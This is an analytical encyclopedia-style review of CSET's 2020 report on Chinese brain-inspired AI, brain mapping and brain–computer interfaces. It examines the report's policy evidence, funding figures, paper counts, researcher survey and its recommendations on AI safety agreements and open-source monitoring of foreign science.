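# "China AI-Brain Research": the 2020 CSET report on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain–computer interfaces in China

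## The report and the three research fields it surveys

*China AI-Brain Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, surveys Chinese efforts to combine artificial intelligence with neuroscience. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in September 2020. CSET studies how new technologies affect security and writes for policymakers, and the survey's recommendations are meant for the US government.

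William C. Hannas, the lead author, came to CSET from the Central Intelligence Agency. According to his staff biography, CSET's *William Hannas*, he was a member of the agency's Senior Intelligence Service and an "executive expert for advanced technical projects". While teaching Chinese at Georgetown, he had monitored Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from published material. The survey's method follows from that career, as the team read Chinese journals, government notices and laboratory websites in the original. Huey-Meei Chang, a CSET research analyst, signed the introduction with him. Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist, appraised the science, Catherine Aiken helped to run a questionnaire among Chinese researchers, and Daniel Chou handled the publication data. The five wanted to know what China's programme was for, who ran it, how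 good the research was, how much it owed to foreign science and where it was heading.

"China AI-Brain Research" found that China had pursued a genuine nationwide programme since 2016 to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, and that its scientists were working on the same hard problems as their colleagues abroad. The report saw no sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks, was close. It also concluded that the United States was badly placed to notice if that changed, and recommended a central body of open-source specialists to monitor developments.

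"China AI-Brain Research" uses "merge", a translation of the Chinese *hunhe*, which also means "hybrid", in two senses. The modest sense is AI that works more comfortably with people, for instance in supporting their decisions, and the literal one is erasing the difference between how brains and machines operate. Three fields of research contribute to both: brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain–computer interfaces.

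### Brain-inspired AI

Hannas and colleagues distinguish three levels of brain-inspired AI. In the loosest sense, all AI qualifies, because brains are the only model of intelligence that engineers have had, and neural networks took their layers and weighted connections from biology. A narrower sense, which they call "weak" brain-inspired AI, covers attempts to reproduce a particular mental skill, such as intuitive reasoning or telling an object from its background, whether or not the program works as a brain does. In "strong" brain-inspired AI, researchers write accurate mathematical descriptions of the neural processes behind a behaviour, then run them on a computer to reproduce it.

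"China AI-Brain Research" is mainly concerned with strong brain-inspired AI. This differs from "strong AI", an older name for human-level AI, although some researchers think that human-level AI will require strong brain-inspired AI. The report does not always distinguish strong from weak brain-inspired AI. Its executive summary refers to AI that "models aspects of human cognition", a description that also fits much weak brain-inspired AI.

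The case for copying neurons rested on the faults of machine learning in 2020. Systems were good at only one task, needed many examples, each shown many times, and used a lot of hardware and electricity. A human brain, by contrast, weighs three pounds and runs on 25 watts. If its efficiency comes from computing principles that neuroscientists can identify, engineers might build those principles into machines. It is uncertain whether such principles exist and whether they would work in silicon.

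The gap between a standard network and a brain begins with the single unit. An ordinary artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The formula does not include time. The same inputs always give the same output, and the unit keeps no trace of earlier inputs, though some networks gain a memory by feeding outputs back in as inputs.

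*Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of a chapter in the online textbook Neuronal Dynamics, describes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a model that treats the cell membrane as an imperfect capacitor. Incoming current charges the membrane, and the charge slowly drains away.

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R·I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, u₀ is its resting value, I(t) is the incoming current and R is the resistance of the leak. The time constant τ, which equals R times the membrane's capacitance, sets how fast the voltage decays and is around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron. When u rises to a threshold ϑ, the neuron fires a spike, u drops at once to a reset value below ϑ, and the charging starts again.

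Suppose that each incoming pulse lifts a neuron's voltage 60 per cent of the way from rest to threshold. Two pulses that arrive together make the neuron fire. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the effect of the first has decayed from 60 to 22 per cent when the second arrives, so the total reaches only 82 per cent and the neuron does not fire. With these numbers, the pulses must arrive within about 4 milliseconds of each other to make it fire. The timing of signals therefore carries information, and this is the idea behind spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by timed pulses.

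Hannas and colleagues get this contrast wrong at one point. They write that the integrate-and-fire neuron "informs most ML" (machine learning) and call it inadequate, but most machine learning uses the static unit. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the simplest member of a family of spiking models, and *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* likewise describes a cell that spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. The error doesn't weaken their argument. The complaint they quote in support, about algorithms that "assume static data", is a fair description of ordinary networks, and those networks are less like the brain than their sentence implies.

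Integrate-and-fire neurons are a drastic simplification. They leave out the shape of the spike and the membrane changes that produce it. Hannas and colleagues list other features that a faithful model would need, including brain-wide rhythms, chemicals that act outside synapses, and the cortex's links with deeper structures. They expected researchers to add these slowly and piecemeal.

"China AI-Brain Research" identifies spiking networks (software) and neuromorphic chips (hardware) as likely parts of a solution. The chips use analogue or mixed analogue and digital circuits that imitate the layout or signalling of neurons. One Chinese example is Tianjic, which Shi Luping developed at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Enthusiasts hoped that such systems would scale to trillions of connections, run cheaply and learn from a single pass through the data. The report calls these features "aspirational",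 and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American brain-research institute, warned of serious limits in both the hardware and the algorithms.

### Connectomics

Connectomics is the mapping of a nervous system's connections, which researchers need to know to copy the brain's circuits. The connections can be structural (which cell is wired to which), functional (which cells or regions are active together) or effective (which cells or regions cause activity in others). In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched MICrONS, a programme to reverse-engineer a cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and use the findings to improve machine learning. Wang was a consultant to the programme.

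Researchers work at three scales:

- **Macro-scale** maps show connections between whole brain regions, at a resolution of millimetres, and come almost entirely from scanners that image living people.
- **Meso-scale** maps, at hundreds of micrometres, follow genetically defined groups of neurons through the whole brain of an experimental animal such as a mouse.
- **Micro-scale** maps show individual neurons and synapses, the junctions between them, and require an electron microscope.

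To make a micro-scale map, researchers slice dead brain tissue, stain it with heavy metals, photograph the slices and align the images by computer. The next step is to trace each branch of each neuron from one image to the next. A piece of cortex requires hundreds of millions of images, so AI is indispensable for this step. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's "flood-filling networks", which start from a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object. People still check the result, and verifying and labelling the traced cells takes years for a fruit fly.

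Brain mapping has advanced considerably since the CSET survey. For decades the only complete map of an animal's nervous system was that of a roundworm with 302 neurons. Hannas and colleagues contrasted it with a 2020 map of some 25,000 fly neurons, which they called a completed fly brain, though Januszewski and Jain make clear that it covered only half the brain. The international FlyWire consortium later mapped a whole adult fly brain of about 140,000 neurons, which MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* describes as a first for an adult animal capable of complex behaviour. In September 2026 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, Google and their collaborators published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest so far by number of neurons.

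Mammalian brains are much harder to map. In April 2025, MICrONS produced its map of the wiring and activity in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, a sample no larger than a grain of sand. More than 150 researchers had spent seven years on it, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system.

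An engineer could not work out what a brain does from even a perfect wiring map. Wiring limits the possible patterns of activity but does not determine which one occurs, so Hannas and colleagues count functional and effective connections as part of the field. In terms of the equation above, the map shows which neurons send current to which, but not each cell's threshold, time constant or voltage at a given moment, or how connections change as the animal learns. Januszewski and Jain call the connectome "a static resource" that researchers must combine with other information to study learning. Janelia is now acting on the same idea. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the centre expects to raise the number of scientists working on *Danionella*, a tiny see-through fish, from about 10 to 100 or more, because they can watch its entire brain at work while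 it behaves.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records electrical signals from the brain and passes them to a computer, which may turn them into commands for a cursor or an artificial limb. Devices that do only this are "read-only". A "read-write" device also sends signals back by stimulating neurons.

Designers must also choose whether to place a device outside or inside the skull. Non-invasive devices usually rely on electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's activity through electrodes on the scalp. They are safe and cheap, but the signal is slow and ambiguous after crossing the skull. Invasive devices, which sit on or in the brain, record far better but risk causing bleeding, infection and scarring. Both kinds face a deeper difficulty, which Koch described to the authors: "we simply do not understand what is going on at the relevant causal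 level".

As a route to more capable AI, the BCI differs from the other two fields because it need not improve any program. AI helps the interface by finding patterns in noisy signals. The interface might in turn give people direct access to AI, without a keyboard or mouse, and so make a person and an AI more capable together than either is alone. Hannas and colleagues treat this as a possible future and bandwidth as one of the main obstacles.

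A review of the year 2017 credited the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Semiconductors with the fastest scalp interface yet reported, but even that carried only 6.3 bits per second. *Brain–Computer Interface Speller Based on Steady-State Visual Evoked Potential* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) reviews the method behind such speeds, a keyboard of characters that each flicker in their own way. When a person looks at one, the visual part of the brain responds with a matching rhythm, and the computer identifies the character from the EEG.

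An error-free choice among 40 characters carries log₂(40) = 5.3 bits, so at 6.3 bits per second the user makes about 1.2 choices a second. Mistakes reduce the information in each choice to only 4.3 bits at 90% accuracy, by the formula that BCI researchers normally use.

The 6.3 bits per second was also a peak rate. Shi, Miao and colleagues (2023) report it as 376 bits per minute, the highest rate for the 40-character design, in *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface*. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, the average was 325 bits per minute, and it fell to 199 when users spelled freely instead of following a cue.

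By July 2025 the record average was 473 bits per minute, or 7.9 per second, up some 45 per cent in about eight years. Ten people averaged this rate in the online test in *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). Shi and colleagues report a much higher rate of 50 bits per second, but it is a theoretical rate for their best participant. It includes the tenth of a second of signal that the decoder needed but leaves out the time the eyes take to move. In their live test, eight people averaged 366 bits per minute with cues and 223 without.

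Eye movement is now the bottleneck. The 2025 test allowed half a second for each shift of gaze. At that rate, nobody can make more than two choices a second, so a 40-character keyboard cannot exceed 10.6 bits per second, however good its decoder becomes. The decoder detects where a person is looking. This could greatly help someone who cannot speak or type, but it has little to do with merging minds and machines.

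### The research goals

To judge whether Chinese scientists were working on serious problems, Hannas and colleagues needed a yardstick, and they drew up a list of nine goals of AI-brain research worldwide:

- object and scene vision: recognising what is in view
- attention modelling: isolating the information that matters at a given moment
- continual learning: taking on new tasks without forgetting old ones
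- episodic memory: recording particular events together with their context
- intuitive understanding: a grasp of core concepts, whether inborn or abstracted from experience
- imagination: recombining familiar elements in a new setting
- planning: running through possible outcomes on an internal model
- sensemaking: fitting new or ambiguous data into a familiar context
- effective BCI: linking intact brains directly with computers, to treat illness or extend mental abilities

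The list is an imperfect test for the strong kind of brain-inspired AI, because a team can work on continual learning or planning without modelling neurons. "China AI-Brain Research" partly acknowledges this when it says that many of these goals are identical to those of mainstream AI. The tenth item, neuromorphic computing, is more specific. It was added when the Chinese journal articles were sorted by goal, because some of the Chinese researchers who answered the report's questionnaire had named it.

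## The evidence for a national programme

The government documents are the strongest evidence that Hannas and colleagues collected. They leave little doubt that China had a national brain programme and that AI was part of it. They are much weaker evidence that brain research was central to China's AI policy.

### Policy

In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a science plan for 2006–2020 that placed "brain science and cognition" among its top eight topics for basic research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences followed in 2012 with a ten-year project to map the brain's functional connections. The link between these programmes and AI dates from 2015, when the Academy expanded its mapping project and added brain-inspired AI to the title. That year Shanghai's government made "brain science and artificial intelligence" a first-order priority, and Beijing's science commission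 announced a plan with one part on brain medicine and another on brain-inspired computing.

The national government approved the China Brain Project in March 2016, to run until 2030. Its planners called the design "one body, two wings". The body is basic research into how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and BCIs. Hannas and colleagues think the design makes commercial sense because demand for medical products gives scientists a reason to do the harder research. Under this design, a laboratory could also work for the project for years without working on AI.

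In its AI plan of July 2017, the State Council aimed for China to match the world's best by 2020, make breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Hannas and colleagues count 27 uses of "brain" in the plan and 20 of "brain-inspired", though the figures probably overlap because the Chinese for "brain-inspired" contains the Chinese for "brain". Their description of the brain as the "bedrock" of the whole effort is too strong, because only two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory concern the brain, and one of those, "hybrid enhanced" intelligence, also covers cloud robots and teamwork between people and machines. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a follow-up by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), quotes the first area on the list, big-data intelligence.

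In August 2017 the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of state grants to individual scientists, invited proposals for 25 AI projects in ten areas. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, describe most of the projects as brain-related, but only two of the ten areas mention the brain. The others include machine reading of Chinese and parallel processing. In January 2018 the foundation made AI a funding category of its own. One of the category's seven divisions was for AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience, with nine subdivisions that ranged from neural coding to neuromorphic chips. This is better evidence of a national programme, because a funding category gives scientists a standing place to apply for money.

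The scientists' own statements need more caution, because several of the 12 papers by leading Chinese researchers that Hannas and colleagues summarise were appeals for support by people who stood to receive it. Pu Muming, who wrote or co-wrote three of them, ran the Academy's Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai. Another of the 12, from 2017, drew on interviews with about a hundred experts to propose a national leading group and closer links between ministry and local projects. Hannas and colleagues took this paper as a sign that the programme was already moving from consensus to "realization", although it was only a proposal.

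### The claim that brain research came first

Hannas and colleagues argue repeatedly that China took up the combination of AI and brain science before AI itself, and this is the first reason they give for regarding the programme as credible. Much of the argument depends on the wording of official documents. The earliest ministry-level notice in which they found the term "artificial intelligence" dates from July 2015, nine years after brain science entered the State Council's plan. A year later, the State Council's list of major projects in its five-year science plan placed brain research fourth and did not include AI.

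But the state had paid for AI long before, under other names. *AI in China*, a history on a personal website, describes intelligent computing as a pillar of the 863 Program, a high-technology programme that Deng Xiaoping approved in 1986. Hannas and Chang themselves give firmer evidence in an earlier report on China's access to foreign technology (CSET, 2019). They write that a state key laboratory devoted wholly to AI, at Tsinghua University, dates to 1990. They also mention 863 projects at a university laboratory for machine perception and a national AI association founded in 1981.

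The 2020 report acknowledges that one state key laboratory for AI existed before 2017, but doesn't mention that it was 15 years older than the two state brain laboratories it is contrasted with. The laboratory's name refers to "intelligent technology and systems", and other state laboratories worked on "pattern recognition" or "intelligent information processing", so a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss them all.

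The report counts too much as brain research. Hannas and Chang trace China's use of neuroscience to inform AI back to at least 1999, citing two organisations. One is a laboratory for human–computer interaction, which had "intelligent information processing" in its original name and could as easily count as AI. The other is Pu's "mesoscopic connectome" project. But scientists proposed the word "connectome" only in 2005, according to a note in the report, and in July 2019 Pu was still writing that he hoped to launch an international project of this kind. The 1999 date is probably when his institute was founded.

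The evidence still supports the narrower claim that brain research won a place among the major projects of the 2016 five-year plan and AI did not. But the lead was short, and the two policies developed side by side. In May 2016 four ministries issued a three-year AI programme. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the drafters of the 2017 plan counted this programme among its foundations. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) reports that the central authorities had approved the drafting of a national AI plan by July 2016, the same month as the list that omitted AI.

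### Institutes

Hannas and colleagues count 30 institutes that worked mainly on brain-inspired AI, connectomics or BCIs. Beijing and Shanghai had the largest clusters, but the rest were spread from Harbin in the north-east to Guangzhou and Shenzhen in the south. At least seven opened in 2018. The geographic spread and recent openings are strong evidence that the programme had reached the provinces, since we would expect both if universities and local governments were responding to the China Brain Project.

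The 30 were not all independent of one another. For example, the Academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology drew on 20 research institutions, and Pu directed both the centre and the Institute of Neuroscience. Founding dates are also uncertain. Hannas and colleagues first dated the centre's launch to 2016, then to 2014 in their 2022 report.

"China AI-Brain Research" also uses the dates to support its claim that brain research came first. The brain institutes' mean founding year is 2013, while the mean for new AI colleges and research institutes is 2017. The report concedes that the comparison is "imperfect" but treats the gap as wide enough to prove the point. The gap does not prove this, because the two series cover different periods. The AI series runs from 2015 to 2019, so a steady flow of openings would produce a mean of exactly 2017, while the brain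 series goes back to 1999. The brain institutes founded since 2015 also have a mean founding year of about 2017.

The late opening of the AI colleges has an administrative explanation. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Kania (2018) described an Education Ministry plan to build up AI as a university discipline, in part by creating new institutes. The opening dates therefore show when universities gave AI its own college, and many universities had already been doing the research for years.

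### Money

The 2020 report contains budgets for only a few organisations:

| Recipient | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Sciences brain atlas project | $84 million | ten years from 2012 |
| HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics | $63 million | five years |
| Chinese Institute for Brain Research, Beijing | $56 million | each year, at full capacity |
| G60 Brain Intelligence Innovation Park, Shanghai | $1.5 billion, then a further $2.85 billion | from 2018; second phase to December 2022 |

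The G60 park is by far the largest item, and its figures are the hardest to interpret. Officially, it is a centre for the "development and transformation" of achievements in brain-inspired technology. In Chinese science policy, "transformation" means turning research into products, so an unknown share of the money may have gone on premises and companies. Hannas and Chang nevertheless present the first $1.5 billion as a budget for brain-inspired AI research.

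Hannas and colleagues refuse to give a national total, and their practical reasons are good. The Natural Science Foundation published a breakdown by subject only for its smaller types of grant. Some projects under the neuroscience-inspired code were conventional AI, while some AI-brain work was funded under other disciplines. Ministries, cities, universities, companies and foreign donors also funded research. The problem extended to AI as a whole. The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) noted that Beijing had never given a clear figure for its total AI investment.

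The last reason is weaker. "China AI-Brain Research" argues that China's visible budgets understate its real effort because it gains so much from foreign technology: "a dollar spent on R&D abroad is a dollar spent for China". Every country benefits from research that others publish, and nobody has measured how much more China gains. The argument also makes the size of the programme impossible to test, because it can explain away any low figure.

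Two years later, Hannas and colleagues published a partial count of the foundation's grants, listing 69 AI-brain grants worth $8.1 million in 2018 and 49 worth $5.6 million in 2019. The average grant was under $120,000. Brain-inspired AI, their main concern, received about $4.5 million over the two years. They describe the data as incomplete, so the fall between 2018 and 2019 may not be real.

The count leaves out two grants because of their size: $10.2 million to Luo Qingming for a system to map whole brains, and $2.8 million to Li Pengcheng for imaging brain connections. Both men worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, the parent of the Suzhou institute. Their grants total $13.0 million, nearly as much as the other 118 combined ($13.7 million). Leaving them out gives a fair idea of the typical grant, but it understates total funding and hides the fact that the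 foundation's largest grants were for instruments to map brains.

### Papers

For a measure of research activity, Hannas and colleagues turned to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of Chinese journal articles. They searched it for short lists of Chinese and English terms, such as "brain-inspired computing" and "connectome", and retrieved some 22,000 documents from 2010 to 2019. They then removed papers that only touched on the subject and chose the final sets by hand. No more than about a tenth of the documents survived. The yearly counts for the three fields include these:

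| Field | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 8 | 58 | 102 | 80 | 89 | 112 |
| Connectomics | 64 | 80 | 105 | 84 | 82 | 79 |
| BCI | 53 | 78 | 67 | 96 | 111 | 112 |

The number of papers on brain-inspired AI grew fourteenfold over the decade, with 561 published in total. Hannas and colleagues infer an "accelerated effort since 2016" to merge AI and neuroscience, but the timing weakens their case. A project approved in March 2016 is very unlikely to have funded the research in that year's papers, and the number of papers fell in 2017. Some of the 2016 peak was probably discussion of the new policy, or older work under a newly fashionable name.

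Hannas and colleagues suggest that connectomics declined after 2016 because its papers were increasingly identified with brain-inspired AI, which made them harder to tag separately. If so, this relabelling must also account for some of the growth in brain-inspired AI. The two fields together had 207 papers in 2016 and 191 in 2019. BCI research rose more steadily, though it dipped in 2016, when the other two peaked.

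The text of the report gives 79 BCI papers for 2019, but the chart shows 112. Since 79 is the connectomics figure for that year, somebody probably read from the wrong chart.

To classify the 561 papers by subject, the team extracted 2,191 keywords and assigned them by hand to the ten topics on their list of research goals. They discarded keywords that were too general, along with papers that had no others. That left 352 papers, or 63 per cent, and every topic had at least some of them. This spread is the report's main statistical support for its claim that Chinese research matched the worldwide agenda. However, keywords cannot distinguish strong from weak brain-inspired AI or show whether a model worked.

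The counts also do not show whether China was ahead of other countries. There is no equivalent figure for another country, and the search left out papers that Chinese scientists wrote in English, the language of the international journals where leading groups compete. The report gives no total for Chinese AI papers either, so it is unclear how large a part of the field brain-inspired AI was. The 2022 report counts 1,037 AI papers in CNKI journals in 2015 from a single school at Wuhan University, while the hand-picked set for brain-inspired AI had 58 from the entire country. The later search must have been far looser, since the school teaches information management, but brain-inspired AI still looks like a small specialism.

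### Expert judgement

Paper counts do not measure quality, so the report also includes an appraisal by Jennifer Wang, one of its five authors. Her appraisal is informed, though not independent, and is the most candid part of the evidence. She wrote that the more provincial institutes "were happy to take the extra funding in 2016" and carry on with the research they were already doing. If she is right, much of the map of 30 institutes shows where the money went but gives little evidence that the science changed.

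Wang also saw a committed core of researchers, mostly computational neuroscientists who wanted to derive general principles of computing from brain data. They led the new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai and had held annual conferences since 2016. Wang thought China was quickly catching up with Western institutes in this research. The evidence for this is largely papers accepted at general AI conferences, where most of the work is unrelated to brains.

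More specific evidence comes from April 2020, when the Academy's Institute of Automation ranked in the top ten, with Princeton and MIT, in an open competition to trace neurons through microscope images. The competition tested the institute against foreign teams, but only in image analysis. Wang added that China had not needed to innovate in connectomics hardware because its scientists worked on larval zebrafish, which are small and nearly transparent.

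The report gives conflicting accounts of China's brain-mapping methods. The Suzhou institute was building an atlas of the mammalian brain with its own optical technique, and the Institute of Automation had published a human atlas of 246 regions from brain scans. David Markowitz, who managed the American MICrONS programme, said that China's functional connectomics relied entirely on magnetic resonance imaging, as far as anyone knew, but Wang described recordings of neurons in live fish. The report does not reconcile the two accounts, and the discrepancy suggests that even well-placed Americans had an incomplete view of the work.

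The bluntest criticism came from Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, who said the Academy's atlas project, then in its eighth year, had "netted only modest new scientific insights" and pointed to the absence of papers in top-ranked journals. Hannas and colleagues put the remark in a footnote. It is not a judgement of Chinese brain science in general, since it concerns one project and Koch also praised the work at Suzhou, according to Hannas and Chang. Still, the atlas was the oldest and best documented part of the programme, and the Academy had called its expanded version the world's first practical integration of neuroscience and intelligence technology.

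### Foreign ties and claimed advantages

The whole programme drew on foreign science. Of the 20 leading figures whom Hannas and colleagues profile, at least 14 had studied or worked abroad. The Institute of Automation sent more than 320 staff on foreign exchanges each year and received over 700 visitors. Fudan University's brain-inspired institute in Shanghai claimed to have the world's largest brain-science database, but part of this was access to American and British collections.

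China had a deliberate policy of recruiting researchers. A 2016 Communist Party catalogue of specialists sought from overseas listed brain-inspired computing third in its first category, after core and applied mathematics. The 2017 AI plan called for "special channels and policies" to attract leading AI researchers. In 2018 the science ministry allowed foreign scientists with Chinese employers to lead major AI projects, even if they also held a post abroad. At one brain laboratory, 17 of the 32 staff had come through talent programmes.

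Hannas and colleagues treat all this as a better guide to China's prospects than the country's budgets. It does show that the government wanted the field to grow and that Chinese laboratories knew the latest foreign work. But international advisory boards, exchanges and joint laboratories are normal in science, and the report does not compare China's with anyone else's. The 2022 report mentions that Koch himself was by then on the advisory board of the Chinese Institute for Brain Research. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) judged that the main practices used to transfer technology were not illegal, though many of the transfers, and possibly most, went unmonitored.

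"China AI-Brain Research" lists several other advantages: national commitment, looser limits on experiments, plentiful data with fewer privacy concerns, and AI talent. As evidence of talent, Hannas and Chang calculate that half the papers at AAAI 2020, a major AI conference, had at least one author at a Chinese institution. That figure covers all AI research, not just brain-inspired AI. The report offers little evidence that China's data advantage extended to brain recordings.

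The report's most concrete example is China's supply of laboratory monkeys, the largest in the world. Breeding had shrunk elsewhere, while Chinese centres raised large numbers of the animals at a fraction of the cost. Pu's group had also cloned monkeys to remove genetic differences between them. Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany, planned to run a $106 million primate centre in Shanghai with Pu.

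Monkeys matter most for implanted BCIs, because the most advanced experiments of the time used macaques. Their value for brain-inspired AI is more speculative, because it depends on researchers finding a useful principle in the data. Hannas and Chang acknowledge in a note that the supply of monkeys could be a handicap if it draws scientists away from studying people, since findings in monkeys do not always transfer to humans. The benefit for BCIs was also still to come in 2020, when Wang knew of few Chinese studies that had put implants in human patients.

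## From a survey of scientists to security advice

Hannas and colleagues sent Chinese researchers a questionnaire asking what they expected, and very few replied. The answers appear to support the report's security conclusions that brain-inspired AI would not produce AGI soon and that Chinese scientists would welcome international agreements on AI safety, though the second conclusion is much less certain than it looks.

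### The questionnaire

The team wrote 42 questions in English, translated them into Chinese and invited 842 researchers to answer online between 5 January and 4 March 2020. 390 were specialists in brain-inspired AI, and 452 were "generalists", who worked on AI or neuroscience but not specifically on brain-inspired AI. Reminders went out during the Spring Festival holiday, while COVID-19 was spreading, and only 49 people sent complete replies (24 specialists and 25 generalists), a response rate of 5.8 per cent.

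About 74 per cent expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI eventually, including 83 per cent of specialists (20 of 24) and 64 per cent of generalists (16 of 25). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Hannas and colleagues nevertheless describe the specialists, "who face real problems", as the more pessimistic group, which is true only of timing. Most specialists who expected AGI thought it was more than ten years away, while the generalists were evenly split between five to ten years and more than ten.

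Among respondents who expected AGI, 63 per cent thought it was more than ten years away. As many as 13 of the 49 respondents may have expected it by about 2030, so they were far from unanimous that AGI was distant.

About 84 per cent of respondents thought that brain-inspired AI would have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches. They were wrong, because the main advances of those years came from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and do not model how neurons work. This is a reason to give less weight to the same people's views on AGI, whether optimistic or sceptical.

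Respondents' answers about their own working conditions were probably more reliable. About 92 per cent said inadequate basic research was an obstacle to China's AI programme, while only 16 per cent said inadequate funding was.

### What the 96 per cent means

The most important survey result for the report's advice is that 96 per cent of respondents, about 47 of 49, agreed that the safety of next-generation AI requires international structures and agreements. In the conclusion, Hannas and colleagues attribute this view to "Chinese scientists" without repeating the number surveyed.

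A small sample can still be informative if it is random. If the 49 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 47 out of 49, which allows for chance in the sampling, would run from roughly 86 to 99 per cent. Support for agreements would then be overwhelming.

However, the sample was not random, because researchers decided for themselves whether to reply. Nobody knows what the other 793 thought, and the share among all 842 depends almost entirely on them:

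| If, among the 793 who did not reply, | the share in favour among all 842 is |
|---|---|
| nobody agreed | 47 ÷ 842 = 6% |
| half agreed | about 53% |
| everybody agreed | 840 ÷ 842 = nearly 100% |

The extremes are implausible, but the survey cannot rule them out. The replies may also be skewed in favour of international agreements. About 86 per cent of respondents had studied or worked abroad, and almost all worked regularly with foreign scholars. Such scientists were probably more willing than their colleagues to answer an American research centre, and they may also be keener on international agreements. It is also easy to favour agreements in general, and a scientist who does so could still object to foreign inspectors in the laboratory.

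A separate question was about "the general level of concern in China around AI safety". Of the 49 respondents, 35 chose "moderate", 11 said there was none and three chose "significant". Eight of these 11 were specialists. Hannas and colleagues take this as a sign of the specialists' own "lesser concern with AI safety", but the question was about concern in China, and a specialist who saw none might have been alarmed by its absence. The conclusion contrasts politicians with scientists who have "high levels of safety concern", although neither question measured how worried the scientists were.

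### The security argument

Hannas and colleagues thought China was unlikely to achieve AGI soon, because its brain programme was at an early stage and the published literature showed no breakthrough in key areas. They were less confident about the period beyond about ten years, when "potentially troublesome aspects" of this research, or of AI generally, might emerge.

Nothing in the report's evidence supports ten years in particular. The figure matches one of the survey's answer bands, and respondents who chose that band were forecasting only the results of brain-inspired AI. AGI could arrive sooner by another route, and a forecast about brain-inspired AI would not cover that.

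The report also warns of a blending of people and machines, a danger that does not require AGI and could come earlier. The evidence is one quotation from a "credible Chinese source", who predicted that AI would become part of human beings and called a blend "without barriers" inevitable. The Washington Times (2025) attributes the words to Ming Dong of Tianjin University, whose research centre had developed a chip for brain–computer interfaces. Ming was an expert but also an advocate for his own field. The prediction has no date, so it does not support the report's claim that the scenario is "plausible over a shorter term".

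Hannas and colleagues also don't explain what harm the blending would do. A later CSET presentation to senior US officials, quoted in The Washington Times, is a little clearer. It describes Chinese work on BCIs to "augment human cognition" and improve teamwork between people and machines. The worry is presumably that people with such devices would outperform those without them, in war or in research. Present interfaces are nowhere near this, since even the fastest scalp devices only detect where the user is looking.

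The authors concluded that none of this justified an AI "race", and they found no provocation for one in their data. That is a fair reading of the institutes, grants and papers. One of their endnotes, however, discusses the State Council's aim, in the 2017 AI plan, of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and connects the phrase with a scenario in which a country uses an early lead in AI to pull so far ahead that others can no longer compete. If the State Council meant this, its aim is just the kind of provocation the authors said they did not find. The phrase may equally express ordinary industrial ambition, and the report does not settle which meaning was intended.

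### Agreements and monitoring

The first recommendation is for governments to pursue international conventions and safeguards for next-generation AI. Since Chinese politicians might not share the scientists' views, Hannas and colleagues suggest identifying leading researchers who care about safety and can reach decision-makers, or who have enough standing to influence their colleagues. They expected China's political leaders to listen to such researchers because many of those leaders have technical backgrounds.

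The survey was anonymous, so it can't be used to identify negotiating partners. The report's list of 20 leading figures is more useful. Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation sat on a national expert committee on AI governance in 2019. This part of the advice doesn't depend on the 96 per cent figure, because a government looking for negotiating partners needs a few influential people, and it makes little difference whether they speak for half their profession or nearly all of it.

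The second recommendation is for a US government body, possibly outside the intelligence agencies, to monitor foreign science daily through published sources. It would look for AI or neuroscience programmes, in China or elsewhere, that "approach danger points". Hannas and colleagues considered existing American efforts fragmentary and short-lived, and thought they gave the false impression that somebody was keeping watch. China had run its own monitoring system since the 1950s.

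"China AI-Brain Research" does not define what counts as a danger point. Its list of research goals is too broad to serve as warning signs, because Chinese scientists were already working on all of them in 2020. A monitoring body would need something more specific, such as a spiking network that matched ordinary networks on a hard task, or an implant that improved a healthy person's memory.

Hannas and colleagues join the two recommendations under the motto "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. The comparison is only partly apt. In arms control, the two sides agree on limits and how to check them, whereas open-source monitoring requires no agreement, and without one there is no promise to verify. Monitoring can reveal what scientists publish, but a laboratory that broke a safety agreement could hide it by not publishing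 the work.

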